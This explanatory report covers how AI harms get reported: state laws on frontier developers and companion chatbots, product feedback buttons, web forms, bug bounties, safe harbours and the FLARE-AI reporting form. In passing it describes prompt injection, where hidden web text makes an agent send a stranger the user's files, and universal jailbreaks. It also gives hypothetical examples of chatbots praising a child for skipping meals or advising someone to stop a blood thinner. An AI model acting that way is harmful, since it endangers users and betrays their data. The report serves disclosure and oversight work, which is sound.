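The state reporting deadlines give developers a reason to read messages sent through the contact route. In California, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. In New York and Illinois, it must report within 72 hours of learning enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If the injured worker's employer emails the developer's support address on a Friday evening, the 72 hours might run out on Monday evening. If nobody opened the message until Tuesday, the developer would have to argue to an attorney general that it learned nothing before then.

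### Federal attempts to override the state laws

These requirements could change if Congress overrides state AI laws. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts (takes precedence over) it. President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation shortly before New York enacted the RAISE Act (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*). An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself, so legislation is the more serious threat.

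In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would ban certain state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* quotes the draft as covering laws "targeting the development of AI models". A state could argue that a contact address concerns releasing a model, not developing it. That argument might save the clause, but it is weak because the clause is part of an act about frontier developers.

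Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that senators were negotiating another draft in September, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. Neither this draft nor the earlier one had become law by mid-September, and SB 53 remained in force.

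If Congress overrides the three acts, developers will no longer have to publish a contact route unless the federal law contains a similar duty. In Illinois, the duty could lapse even without pre-emption. The state's emergency agency must designate federal rules whose incident reporting and audits are at least equivalent to the state's own, and a developer that follows those rules counts as complying with the whole Illinois act to that extent. The designated rules do not have to include a way for the public to contact the developer.

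## California's duty to take reports about companion chatbots

From 1 July 2027, section 21812(d)(7) of California's Business and Professions Code will require an operator that lets children use a companion chatbot to provide "a public incident reporting mechanism". Third parties must be able to use it to report an incident regarding a child safety risk directly to the operator. This newer law concerns only the safety of children, whereas the frontier laws' contact clause applies to developers and does not specify what the messages must be about.

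The clause is part of SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the official text. The act is also called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. *A Victory for Children*, a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office, describes the act as the most comprehensive protection in the United States for children who use chatbots. The reporting duty is one sentence long, and legislators removed about half of that sentence three days before the final votes.

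In a hypothetical case, a swimming coach learns that a 14-year-old on her team has been skipping meals. The girl shows her a conversation in which a companion chatbot praised her for it. The coach photographs the screen and wants to report it to the company, but she doesn't have an account there.

### Which chatbots and operators the duty covers

SB 1119 uses the definition of a companion chatbot from SB 243, a 2025 California law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) summarises this as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", for instance by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Bots used only for customer service or business purposes are exempt, as are video game characters and stand-alone smart speakers, so the pharmacy chain's chatbot would probably not need a reporting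 channel under SB 1119.

General-purpose assistants probably count as companion chatbots, because the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, regardless of what the company sells it for. TechNet, a technology trade association, complained about this breadth in a letter quoted in the bill's record at CalMatters (2026). An Assembly analysis of the final text calls ChatGPT a companion chatbot.

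An operator is anyone who makes such a chatbot available to a user in California, except colleges that offer one only for education and organisations that offer one only to their own staff. The reporting duty has no revenue or computing threshold. The American Innovators Network objected that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026). A five-person company that runs a companion app on a rented model needs a reporting channel. The model's developer does not need one unless it also offers a companion chatbot, and the company has no duty to forward the coach's report to the developer.

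The duty also depends on whether the operator admits children. An operator that determines users' ages, mainly from a signal sent by the phone's operating system or app store, must have a reporting channel if it lets children in. One that chooses not to determine ages must give every user the protections meant for children, including the channel. One that bars children needs only to publish a description of how it checks ages.

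If the swimmer got into an adults-only app on her older brother's phone, the company might have no duty to provide a reporting channel, even though it would need to know that its age check had failed. A prosecutor could argue that a company with a useless age check "permits" children to use its chatbot, but the act does not define the word.

The duty applies for as long as children can use the chatbot, even if it was available before July 2027 and has had no new release since.

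### What counts as a child safety risk

A *child safety risk* is a reasonably foreseeable risk of a "covered harm" to someone under 18. The harm has to come from the child's use of a companion chatbot, and there are four kinds:

- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm
- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child
- a highly offensive intrusion on privacy rights that state or federal law protects
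- discrimination that breaks state or federal law

The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter from five business groups about an earlier draft, objects to the emotional harm test, arguing that children differ so much in age, resilience and support at home that "severe" harm is highly subjective. The complaint is fair, and it is also a good reason to keep the legal test off a reporting form. The coach can describe what she saw on the phone, but she can't know how a hypothetical reasonable child would have reacted.

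The act does not define "incident", but the incident only has to concern a *risk*, so probably nobody needs to have been harmed. If the girl has missed a few lunches and is otherwise well, the coach can still report the conversation, because physical harm is foreseeable if it continues. Longpre and colleagues would call this a hazard.

It is less clear whether every breach of the act qualifies. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from doing 14 things with a child, including encouraging disordered eating, claiming to be conscious and using excessive praise. A father who reports that a chatbot told his son it had feelings may have found a breach, but he might struggle to show a foreseeable risk of severe harm. The operator would be unwise to reject his report on that ground, because the report may be the first sign that the operator's measures are failing.

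The clause does not cover some dangers to children. If an adult uses a chatbot to write threatening messages to a child, the harm does not come from the child's own use, so the operator has no duty under this clause to take a report about it.

### Who can report

The act doesn't define "public" or "third party" either. "Public" most likely means open to anyone, because a form that only account holders can open would exclude many of the people the clause is most obviously for, such as teachers, doctors and the coach. It could instead mean that the public can see the reports, but the act uses the same phrase for a complaints system at the Attorney General's office and doesn't require that office to publish complaints.

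California's legislators have written a clearer rule for social media. According to CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025), platforms must let any individual report cyberbullying, "whether or not that individual has a profile". SB 1119 lacks these words, so a company might argue that it can require an account. This argument seems weak because the person reporting is by definition someone other than the company, and often isn't the user either.

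It is less clear whether the swimmer can report the chatbot herself. In ordinary usage, the operator and the user are the two parties to the conversation, so the coach would be a third party but the swimmer would not. The act also uses "child user" wherever it plainly means a child who uses the chatbot, so the drafters may have chosen "third party" deliberately.

However, the act also requires a "third-party auditor", meaning one from outside the operator. In that sense the girl is a third party too, and she is a member of the public in any case. A separate paragraph requires operators to design the interface so that children and parents can find and use its protections. By 1 January 2028, and every two years after that, operators must test with samples of children and parents whether safety features are easy to find. If a reporting button counts as a safety feature, the legislators expected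 children to use it.

A court might still hold that the clause guarantees access only to people other than the user. An operator would gain almost nothing from relying on that reading, because it would have to ask people who they are and then turn away the child at risk. It makes more sense to accept reports from everyone and ask about their relationship to the child.

### What the legislature removed

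The first full draft would have let people see what others had reported. Successive amendments reduced this access and finally removed it.

| Version of the bill (2026) | What the channel had to show |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Other reports made through it |
| 28 April and 25 June | High-level summaries of other reports |
| 17 August | High-level summaries of *substantiated* reports, and the yearly number of reports sent to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children |
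| 28 August, later enacted | Nothing |

*Companion chatbots* (2026), by the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, describes the March draft, which would have let the coach look for other reports of a chatbot praising children who skipped meals. If she, a journalist or a researcher had found 30, they would have known that the girl's conversation was not an isolated case. Under the enacted text, only the operator can make that comparison, and it does not have to act on the result.

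The August draft also affected whether operators had to investigate reports. An operator can't publish summaries of substantiated reports unless somebody has decided which reports are substantiated, and the word "substantiated" was the only part of the clause that implied any investigation. The enacted clause requires operators to provide a way to send a report but, like the frontier laws' contact clause, doesn't expressly require anyone to read, record, investigate or answer it.

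The published analyses of the final bill do not explain the cut. Privacy is a likely reason for the first change, from reports to summaries, which the bill's author accepted in committee in April. Strangers who file reports should not be able to read a parent's account of a daughter's self-harm, and people at her school might recognise her even with her name removed.

Business pressure probably had more to do with the final cut. The California Chamber of Commerce did not mention the reporting channel in its April letter, but it opposed publishing risk assessments because they could become "fodder for litigation". Summaries of substantiated reports would carry the same danger, since each would be close to an admission. The amendments of 28 August also let operators post a high-level summary of each audit instead of a redacted copy, and dropped a plan to give researchers access to audit data.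 The removal of the report summaries fits this pattern, but this evidence is circumstantial.

An operator can still publish summaries, but it would need to leave out details that could identify a child. Its lawyers would presumably raise the Chamber's objection.

### Duties that a report can trigger

What an operator learns from a report can trigger its other duties under the act. If an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must notify a parent as soon as practicable, if it can. It must also spend at least three years keeping the records of conversations that indicate self-harm or a risk of it, and it cannot delete the child's account while it has to keep those records.

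The draft of 17 August applied similar duties to an operator that "knows, or has reason to know", and gave it 12 hours to meet them. An unread email from a school nurse would arguably have counted as reason to know. The enacted text refers only to what the operator knows, so a company that doesn't read its email may have a better defence than under the draft. This creates an unfortunate incentive not to read reports, though a court may have little sympathy for a company that avoided reading reports about children.

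Urgent reports can also help an operator determine that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm by a child user. The operator must then either notify a linked parent's account, where this is safe, or give the child a direct connection to a crisis helpline. A friend's message may include the fact that makes the threat credible, such as something the child said at school but never typed into the chatbot.

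### Penalties, lawsuits and audits

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. Only the Attorney General can ask for an injunction, which could require an operator to open a reporting channel.

The act doesn't make clear which children a missing channel "affects". Suppose an operator has 10,000 child users in California and negligently provides no way to report. If all of them are affected, the maximum penalty is $50 million. If the only affected children are three whose parents tried to report something and could not, it is $15,000. A prosecutor would find it much easier to count the children whose parents tried to report.

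The act doesn't let families sue over a missing reporting channel. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf, can sue for a violation of paragraphs (1) to (5) of section 21812(d), but the reporting duty is in paragraph (7). Until the amendments of 28 August, the right to sue covered any violation of the act. If the swimmer ends up in hospital, her parents could sue the operator for not taking reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from encouraging disordered eating. The coach's report could help them by showing that the operator had been warned, and when. The act also preserves claims under other laws.

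Independent audits cover the reporting channel. The auditor must describe the operator's policies and controls for complying with all of section 21812(d), and any material deviation from the act. An operator needs its first audit by 1 January 2029, or before it first makes a companion chatbot public if that is later, and another every two years. It also needs one before any substantial modification that its own assessment shows would increase the risk to children. The act contains two versions of the audit section, with the same dates in both. Which version applies depends on what happens to another bill, AB 1405.

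Operators with less than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year are exempt from audits until 2032. A small companion app's reporting channel could therefore run for four and a half years before an auditor looked at it, and a larger operator's could run for 18 months. After an audit, the public will get only a high-level summary, which may not mention the channel.

### Complaints to the Attorney General

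By 1 January 2028, the Attorney General must open a separate system for consumer complaints about companion chatbots. It will accept complaints on more subjects than operators have to. A complaint need not concern children or a chatbot that allows them, so an adult who has been harmed can use the system, as can a parent whose child got into an adults-only app. The act's term here is "consumers", which might not cover the coach, though it would be odd for the office to refuse her complaint.

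The Attorney General can compare complaints about different companies, demand an operator's full audit report for cause, and sue. The office cannot change a model, and it has no duty under the act to forward complaints to operators or answer the people who send them. The coach should therefore report to the operator first if she wants the chatbot to stop praising children for not eating. She could also complain to the state if the operator ignores her or has no working channel for reports.

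### Earlier chatbot laws and the social media model

SB 243, the 2025 law, does not require operators to take reports from users or anyone else. It requires them to have a protocol for conversations about suicide, to tell people they are talking to an AI where they might otherwise be misled, and to warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. From July 2027, operators must also send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that includes how often they referred users to crisis services. These referral counts come from the operators' own systems, so they will omit cases the software failed to notice. Other states are now replicating SB 243, according to the California Chamber of Commerce, but a state that copies only this law will not require operators to provide a reporting channel.

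Legislators who want to add a duty to take reports might borrow the rules for social media, where a person reports a post and the company decides whether to take it down. This works reasonably well for posts because the moderator can open the same post that the person reported, and nobody else will see it once it is removed.

Usually only one person sees a chatbot's answer. If the operator deletes the conversation about skipped meals, the chatbot remains just as likely to praise the next child who skips lunch, and staff lose the evidence they need to find out why it responded that way. In the most serious cases, SB 1119 instead requires operators to keep the conversation. There is also no author to warn or suspend, so the operator has to change the model, its instructions or its filters, which may take much longer than deleting a post. If a law set a deadline for removing the reported content,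 a company could meet it by deleting the chat without fixing the fault.

Someone who complains about a post can also usually send a link to it, whereas the coach has a photograph of a screen. The operator may be unable to find the conversation without knowing which account the girl used. If staff do find it, they shouldn't tell the coach what else the girl wrote. A law on chatbot reports would do better to require operators to acknowledge and investigate them than to remove content.

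Takedown suits some of what companion platforms host. According to a news report quoted by the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, users of Character.AI have made millions of bots, some of which imitate parents, girlfriends or therapists. If a teacher finds a character that impersonates one of her pupils, the operator can delete it so that nobody can talk to it again.

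## Choosing the form of the channel

California's companion chatbot law and the contact clause in the frontier laws both let the company choose the form of the reporting channel. The six common forms are a rating button, a report option on a single answer, a public web form, an email address, a feedback command in a coding tool, and a programme for security researchers, which may pay them. These forms differ mainly in who can use them and what the company receives along with the complaint.

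### Rating buttons

When someone presses thumbs-down in the Gemini app, Google receives the conversation as well as the rating. According to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, as it stood in April 2026, the feedback can also include uploaded files and personal content that Gemini took from connected apps. The user can choose a reason, such as "Offensive / Unsafe", and add a comment. People with school accounts, and some with work accounts, can't add a comment or attach anything.

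ChatGPT and Claude have similar buttons, as did Meta AI and xAI's Grok in 2025. The buttons suit small faults that many people run into, because a tap takes almost no effort. They are a poor way to report that a model advised someone to stop taking a blood thinner, because a bare thumbs-down doesn't tell staff whether the answer was dangerous, rude or just too long. The swimming coach can't use them at all, because she has only a photograph of a screen.

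Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version and how the person reached it, whether through the website, the programming interface or another company's product. Most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. The button has an advantage here because the app can attach these details automatically. For its business customers, for example, Anthropic stores the model settings with the rated conversation.

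### A report option on a single answer

A report option also sends the conversation, but using it shows staff that the user considers the problem serious. In ChatGPT, users reach it through the thumbs-down button. By July 2026, OpenAI also had separate report options for shared conversations, GPTs, single conversations with a GPT, and advertisements.

Gemini has a "Report legal issue" option in the menu under each answer. A user who doesn't know whether an answer broke a law might not choose it. Google's office apps have an option labelled just "Report", which sends Google the prompts, the answer, and any documents and emails that Gemini was using as context. An employee who reports a bad summary could therefore also send Google a colleague's email.

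This form is probably the best for reporting dangerous advice, if people can find it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, did field research on ChatGPT's reporting system and concluded that it fell short of baseline expectations, according to MLex's *ChatGPT’s reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns*.

### Google Play's rule for Android apps

Many small companies have to offer such an option to distribute their apps through Google Play. Since early 2024, the store's policy on AI-generated content has required apps that generate content with AI to let users report or flag offensive content without leaving the app. Google also expects app makers to use these reports in filtering and moderation. The policy covers image generators and apps in which a chatbot is a central feature. It exempts apps that only host AI content made elsewhere and those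 that use AI for a limited task such as summarising a book.

The rule applies in every country where the store operates, regardless of a developer's revenue or computing power. A five-person company in Lisbon that wants its companion app in the store must give users a way to flag answers, and Google can remove the app without going to court if it doesn't.

The rule is narrower in other ways. It covers offensive content, which may not include polite advice to stop taking a medicine. It doesn't help people who don't use the app, or require anyone to answer them. The flag goes to the operator, who may have rented the model from someone else. The rule might not apply to the pharmacy chain's app at all if its chatbot is a minor feature.

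### Public web forms and email addresses

A web form can be open to anyone, including the coach and the man's daughter. The company receives only what they type or attach, so it may have to write back to ask for missing information. In August 2026, Anthropic had one form for content in shared conversations and another for any content, including Claude's answers, that someone believed broke its policies or local law. A third form was for *universal jailbreaks*, techniques that consistently get past a model's safety measures across many harmful questions. It accepted only jailbreaks that got the model to give information related to biological threats.

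A form can also lead to a fix that doesn't change the model. In July 2026, OpenAI said its Model Quality team might review reported websites and apply filters to keep ChatGPT from relying on unreliable sources. If the advice about blood thinners came from a bad website, a filter could be the quickest fix.

For models that people download, a form or an email address is almost the only option. When someone runs one of Meta's Llama models on their own computer, Meta has no report button to offer and no record of the conversation. The acceptable use policy for Llama 4, released in April 2025, lists a web form for risky output, a page for security bugs and an email address for policy violations.

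An email address takes a few minutes to set up and doesn't make users categorise their reports. Anthropic's safety address also accepts complaints about safety measures that get in a user's way. A nurse who can't get Claude to discuss overdoses could use it, although she might not think of her problem as a safety issue. The drawback of email is that reports often lack the details staff need to find or reproduce the fault.

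A reporting form or address is useless if people can't find it. In *Just trying to help report errors*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a programmer describes having a request for an image rejected. The error message included instructions to contact the help site if the rejection seemed to be a mistake, and to quote an ID that identified the exact request. The programmer went to the site but found no form. Another user explained that people could make contact through a chat widget in the bottom corner.

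### Feedback commands in coding tools

A coding agent may make a mistake an hour before anyone sees the damage, so a single bad answer often isn't enough to explain what went wrong. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, as of May 2026, a user who types the feedback command in Claude Code sends Anthropic the full conversation history, including code. The user can also choose to create an issue in a public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The command is off by default for people who use Claude through services such as Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry, so they need another way to report problems.

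OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, has a command with the same name. Its prompts let the user include logs or diagnostics, which then go to the tool's maintainers (*Slash commands in Codex CLI*, May 2026).

These commands suit reports that an agent has become forgetful or has deleted the wrong file. Their main weakness is that they send code, which may belong to the user's employer or contain passwords. A programmer who is unsure whether the code is safe to share will reasonably send nothing, or post a vague complaint on X.

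Claude Code also has a survey that handles the problem better. Users first rate how a session is going, and this sends only the rating. Claude Code may then ask for permission to share the transcript with Anthropic, and it uploads the transcript only if the user agrees. Before uploading, it removes text that matches known patterns of passwords for online services, but it leaves the rest of the code unchanged. Other companies could copy this two-step design for ordinary chatbots, where a user may want to complain without sharing the whole conversation.

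### How long companies keep reported conversations

Reporting a fault may give the company more rights over the user's conversation than it had before. The table lists the published terms for five reporting routes.

| Route | What the company receives | How long it keeps it | Can it train models on it? | Date of terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating in ChatGPT | The rating and the whole conversation | No period given in its training policy | Yes | August 2026 |
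| Rating in Claude, consumer plans | The rating and the whole conversation | Up to 5 years | Yes, as the law permits | August 2026 |
| Feedback command in Claude Code | The whole history, including code | 5 years | It may use the feedback to improve its products and services | May 2026 |
| Transcript sent after a Claude Code survey | The transcript and session log | Up to 6 months | No | May 2026 |
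| Rating in Gemini | The rating, the conversation and included content | Up to 3 years | Yes | July 2026 |

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that if people who have opted out of training rate a ChatGPT response, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. Someone who opted out because they discuss their health with ChatGPT could lose that protection by reporting a medical error.

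Gemini's terms could surprise people even more. If a user has turned off the setting that saves their activity, Google normally keeps their chats for 72 hours and doesn't train on them. But when that user submits feedback, Google also collects context that can include the last 24 hours of their chats, and can keep it for up to three years, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. A complaint about a recipe might therefore include that morning's conversation about a divorce. Google disconnects this material from the user's account, but the text could still identify them.

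Staff need to keep some of this material to investigate a report, and they may want to test later models against it. But they don't need permission to train on a conversation to investigate a fault. A company that wants reports about health, children or confidential work should ask for permission to keep the conversation separately from permission to train on it, because otherwise people with the most sensitive problems have a reason not to report them. Anthropic's six-month survey terms show that a developer can manage without permission to train.

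### Vulnerability programmes and bounties

Reporting through a programme for security researchers takes much more work than clicking a rating button. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, revised in April 2026, asks researchers to explain how the attack works, show that it still works on the latest version and include the conversation's ID, which they can get by typing a short command in the chat. The ID should save staff from having to search for the conversation.

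Microsoft pays between $250 and $30,000 under this programme. The highest awards are for conventional weaknesses, such as a flaw that lets an attacker run code. The top award for manipulating the model's inference is $8,000. An attack that hijacks a model with hidden text earns nothing if it affects only the attacker, so the researcher who tested her hidden line on her own account would have to show that it could harm somebody else to earn an award.

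Google started a separate reward programme for AI vulnerabilities in October 2025. By then it had paid more than $430,000 for weaknesses in its AI products, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The top reward is $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses (Infosecurity Magazine, *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*). Some prompt injections (text that hijacks a model) qualify, although both articles list them as out of scope, along with jailbreaks and alignment issues. Longpre and colleagues examined Google's form in January 2026 and found that three of its four categories of prompt attack were in scope, and that Google sent only content violations elsewhere.

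Anthropic runs bounties for security vulnerabilities and for weaknesses in the classifiers that screen Claude's conversations. It runs them through HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes. OpenAI has a security bounty as well as the safety bounty it opened in March 2026. The safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI has a private programme for universal jailbreaks in biology. In 2026 it doubled that programme's reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000.

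A report can easily fall outside two companies' programmes even when both act reasonably. Microsoft tells researchers to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI. A researcher who finds a jailbreak for the OpenAI model behind Copilot would therefore go to OpenAI, whose public safety bounty doesn't accept jailbreaks.

### Whether to pay for reports

Payment makes sense when a report takes skill and the company can check it. Finding hidden text that hijacks an agent at least half the time may take days, and a thief might pay for the discovery. OpenAI defined the challenge for its biology bounty in advance, so it is relatively easy to tell whether someone has beaten it.

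Ordinary bad answers are much easier to produce. If a model gets 1 answer in 100 wrong, a script that asks it 10,000 questions would collect about 100 mistakes. At Microsoft's lowest award of $250 each, these would earn the script's author $25,000, and the company would learn little that it couldn't have learned by running the script itself.

Reports of model behaviour are also difficult to judge one at a time. A bounty panel has to decide whether each submission deserves money, but a wrong answer about one drug may mean little until staff find others like it. Many of the reported problems have no discrete fix, and the company already knows that its models make mistakes. The Microsoft 365 Copilot bounty typically doesn't reward reports of inaccurate or factually incorrect content. In its criteria, Google (2023) also excluded harmful answers that people could already find online, and OpenAI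 has a similar exclusion for information that is easy to find with a search engine.

These exclusions are sensible as rules about what to pay for, but they can leave people with no obvious place to report serious problems. Longpre and colleagues point out that many programmes exclude bias, unfairness and misinformation. A company can pay for such findings if the target is narrow enough, as Twitter did when it offered a bounty for bias in its image-cropping algorithm. A company that doesn't want to pay can still accept the report. Microsoft takes reports of content problems through the same portal as its bounty submissions if the researcher selects "AI derived harm", and Google directs people to the reporting tools in its products.

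Paying for every report would also change who sends them. The man with the bruises wants to protect the next customer, so he doesn't need a $250 reward to report and would probably rather have a reply.

### Terms that protect good-faith researchers

Testing a model's safety often requires behaving like someone who wants to misuse it. A researcher who asks 50 times for a nerve agent recipe may break the terms of service, lose her account and worry about a lawsuit. A *safe harbour* is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules.

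Microsoft's Copilot bounty offers researchers a legal safe harbour and sets rules of engagement. Researchers must avoid harming customers' data, privacy and service. Microsoft also asks them to use a test account and, where possible, to include "MSOBB" in its name, which should help staff tell them apart from attackers.

A company can waive its own legal claims against a researcher, but it can't prevent a prosecutor or another company from taking legal action. This matters for research on AI agents, which often act on other companies' websites and tools. OpenAI's safety bounty requires people who test connections made through MCP, a common standard for linking AI models to outside tools, to comply with the third parties' terms. US copyright law has exemptions for some security research, but Longpre and colleagues describe them as limited.

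A safe harbour that covers only research eligible for a bounty leaves out people who test for bias or dangerous medical advice, because most bounties exclude those subjects. A better one would cover any good-faith report, whether or not the company pays for it. It should also cover account suspensions, since a researcher is probably more likely to lose her account than to be sued. Anthropic, for example, reserves the right to suspend users who often provide manifestly illegal content, although it promises to warn them first.

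Ordinary users rarely need these terms. The man who asked the chatbot about his bruises, for example, broke no rule by asking and wasn't trying to make it give bad advice.

### One entrance or several

Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose separate processes for security and safety. Separate reporting channels fit this proposal because each report goes straight to people who understand it. A security weakness needs a rapid response from specialists, while judging whether output is harmful may need people with experience of moderating social media, and the judgement can vary between societies and over time.

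But this argument is mainly about who should handle a report, and the sender shouldn't have to know how the company organises its staff. Longpre and colleagues found that developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report, which confuses even experienced AI researchers. Several of OpenAI's routes cover the same category of problem, and a parent whose daughter is in danger is unlikely to compare them carefully.

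A company can take reports through one public channel and have several teams handle them. OpenAI already does something like this on a small scale, since its safety and security bounty teams can pass submissions to each other. The drawback is that someone has to sort every report. It also makes sense to keep the report buttons inside the product, as long as those reports reach the same teams. Sexual imagery of children is an exception, because even sending the evidence may be illegal. The form should ask about this before anyone can upload a file, and direct people reporting it to the proper authority.

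### Account holders only, or anyone

If people have to sign in, the company can attach the right conversation to a report, limit spam and write back. In April 2026, Google required people to sign in to give feedback on Gemini or report a general problem. Requiring sign-in is reasonable for a rating button, because the person using it is already in the app.

A developer that accepts reports only from account holders shuts out people like the coach, who may know about harm that never appears in the conversation. It also takes a legal risk under the state laws.

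An open form invites spam and malicious complaints, but a company can deal with these without closing it. Anthropic reserves the right, after a warning, to stop processing notices from users who often send manifestly unfounded ones. OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?* explains that people can report a shared conversation without signing in. Most companies would do best with a button for users and an open form for everyone else. A small company that can afford only one should choose the open form and link to it from the chat.

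### Which form suits which complaint

| Complaint | Best form | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An answer gets a date wrong or takes an irritating tone | Rating button with a comment box | It takes seconds, and staff can count similar complaints |
| A chatbot tells a user to stop taking a blood thinner | Report option on the answer | The company gets the conversation and knows that the problem is serious |
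| A coach sees a chatbot praise a child for skipping meals | Public web form, with an email address as a backup | She needs no account and can attach her photograph |
| A coding agent forgets its instructions and deletes the wrong file | Feedback command | Engineers can trace the mistake through the whole session |
| Hidden text on a web page makes an agent send a stranger the user's files | Vulnerability programme with a bounty and a safe harbour | The finding takes skill, and staff can test it |

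## What to ask the person who reports

People who report a bad answer want few questions, but the staff who receive the report need enough detail to reproduce it. Software companies have long had the same conflict over bug reports. *Issue Tracking Ecosystems* (2025) ranks the steps that reproduce a fault as the most helpful part of a bug report, and treats the effort of supplying such details as a burden on the person reporting. Earlier research described in *Enhancing Mobile App Bug Reporting via Real-time Understanding of Reproduction Steps* (2022) found that the details open-source developers value most are the hardest to provide.

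Telling people to be thorough probably won't solve this. *An Empirical Investigation into the Reproduction of Bug Reports for Android Apps* (2023) found that even among reports of faults that could be reproduced, 92.2% left out at least one necessary step. People most often omitted the section about the phone and software they were using. A company should therefore collect those details automatically where it can, and ask people only about what they alone know.

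### What twelve reporting systems ask

For their paper on FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems from AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. The systems had between 7 and 53 fields. Between June and August 2025, they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The table shows FLARE-AI and six of the systems as they stood between July 2025 and January 2026.

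| Form | Required fields | All fields | Accepts anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security form | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic's security form | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| OpenAI's *Report Content* | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| CERT Coordination Center | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS, which collects attacks on AI systems | 15 | 53 | No |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

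Only 3 of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. Nine have a way to make a report public, and eight coordinate with other organisations. OpenAI's *Report Content* form does none of these things. The researchers identified five recurring problems:

- Channels are hard to find, and people can't easily learn whether they can stay anonymous or what will happen to their report.
- Systems accept different kinds of problem and sort them into incompatible categories.
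- Forms collect different facts and often miss those that staff need for triage.
- Organisations rarely share reports, and have no common format for doing so.
- Few systems tell people what to do about child sexual abuse material.

The experts disagreed about how much to ask. Security researchers feared that too many required fields would discourage people from reporting, while developers wanted more, such as the reporter's country and a reliable way to identify the conversation. The study did not measure how many people each extra question deters.

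### How the FLARE-AI form works

The form opens with three yes-or-no questions. One is about child sexual abuse material, and if the answer is yes, the report stops there. Otherwise, the answers to the other two, about existing harm and bad intent, determine whether the report is classed as a real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard, so the reporter doesn't have to know these terms.

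Six fields are required: an identifier for the reporter, the AI system, the kind of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact, and a timestamp. Contact details are optional, so the identifier presumably doesn't have to be a name or an email address.

Other questions depend on earlier answers. Questions about an attacker's methods appear only if misuse is plausible. Choosing psychological harm brings up a list of narrower categories, such as harassment, and choosing a product brings up links to the policies that the AI's answer may have broken.

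Longpre and colleagues tested early versions of their form on security researchers, who used it to report real flaws they had already found. The testers had trouble with the terminology, needed an "unknown" option for some fields, and wanted to explain each file they uploaded. The team fixed these problems and made other changes after the wider consultation. It moved the question about impact ahead of the description, to guide what people write. It also renamed "policy violations" to "potential policy violations", because filling in the field under its old name seemed to mean admitting wrongdoing. It split severity into two questions, one about individuals and one about society, since flattery, for example, may do little harm to one person but a lot across millions.

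Academic researchers doubted that reporters could identify a flaw's cause, such as training data or hidden instructions, so a public form shouldn't ask for it. It is still worth asking what the right answer would have been, especially if AI does some of the repair work. *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 441 software bug reports and found that a suggested fix was the feature most strongly associated with success. In a smaller test on 65 detailed reports, removing the steps to reproduce the bug made no significant difference. But those agents could inspect the code, whereas nobody can open a model and find the line that gives bad advice about tablets. Instead of suggesting a fix, the man can report what his pharmacist told him.

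At the end, the reporter can download the report as JSON, a text format that labels each fact so software can read it. Another version, JSON-LD, links many of the labels to published definitions, which helps different databases interpret them the same way. The reporter then chooses recipients from a list of developers, agencies and databases, with likely ones already selected. By default, FLARE-AI does not store reports on its server.

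This last step was mostly unfinished when the form launched in July 2026. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes the form as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster triage. The people who tried it were experts, so their sessions are little guide to how a pharmacy's customers would cope. The survey is good evidence of what existing forms leave out, but it doesn't show that six is the right number of required fields.

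### Facts that help an investigator

Developers ask for the version and access route because a fault may occur only with some combinations of the two. Suppose a fault occurs in one in ten attempts, but only in one version reached through one route. An investigator who knows both has an 88% chance of seeing it at least once in 20 attempts. If there are four versions and three routes, an investigator who knows neither would need 20 attempts for each of the 12 combinations, or 240 in total, to have the same chance. Most users don't know the version, so the form should let them leave it blank and ask when the conversation took place. Staff may be able to look up the version from that.

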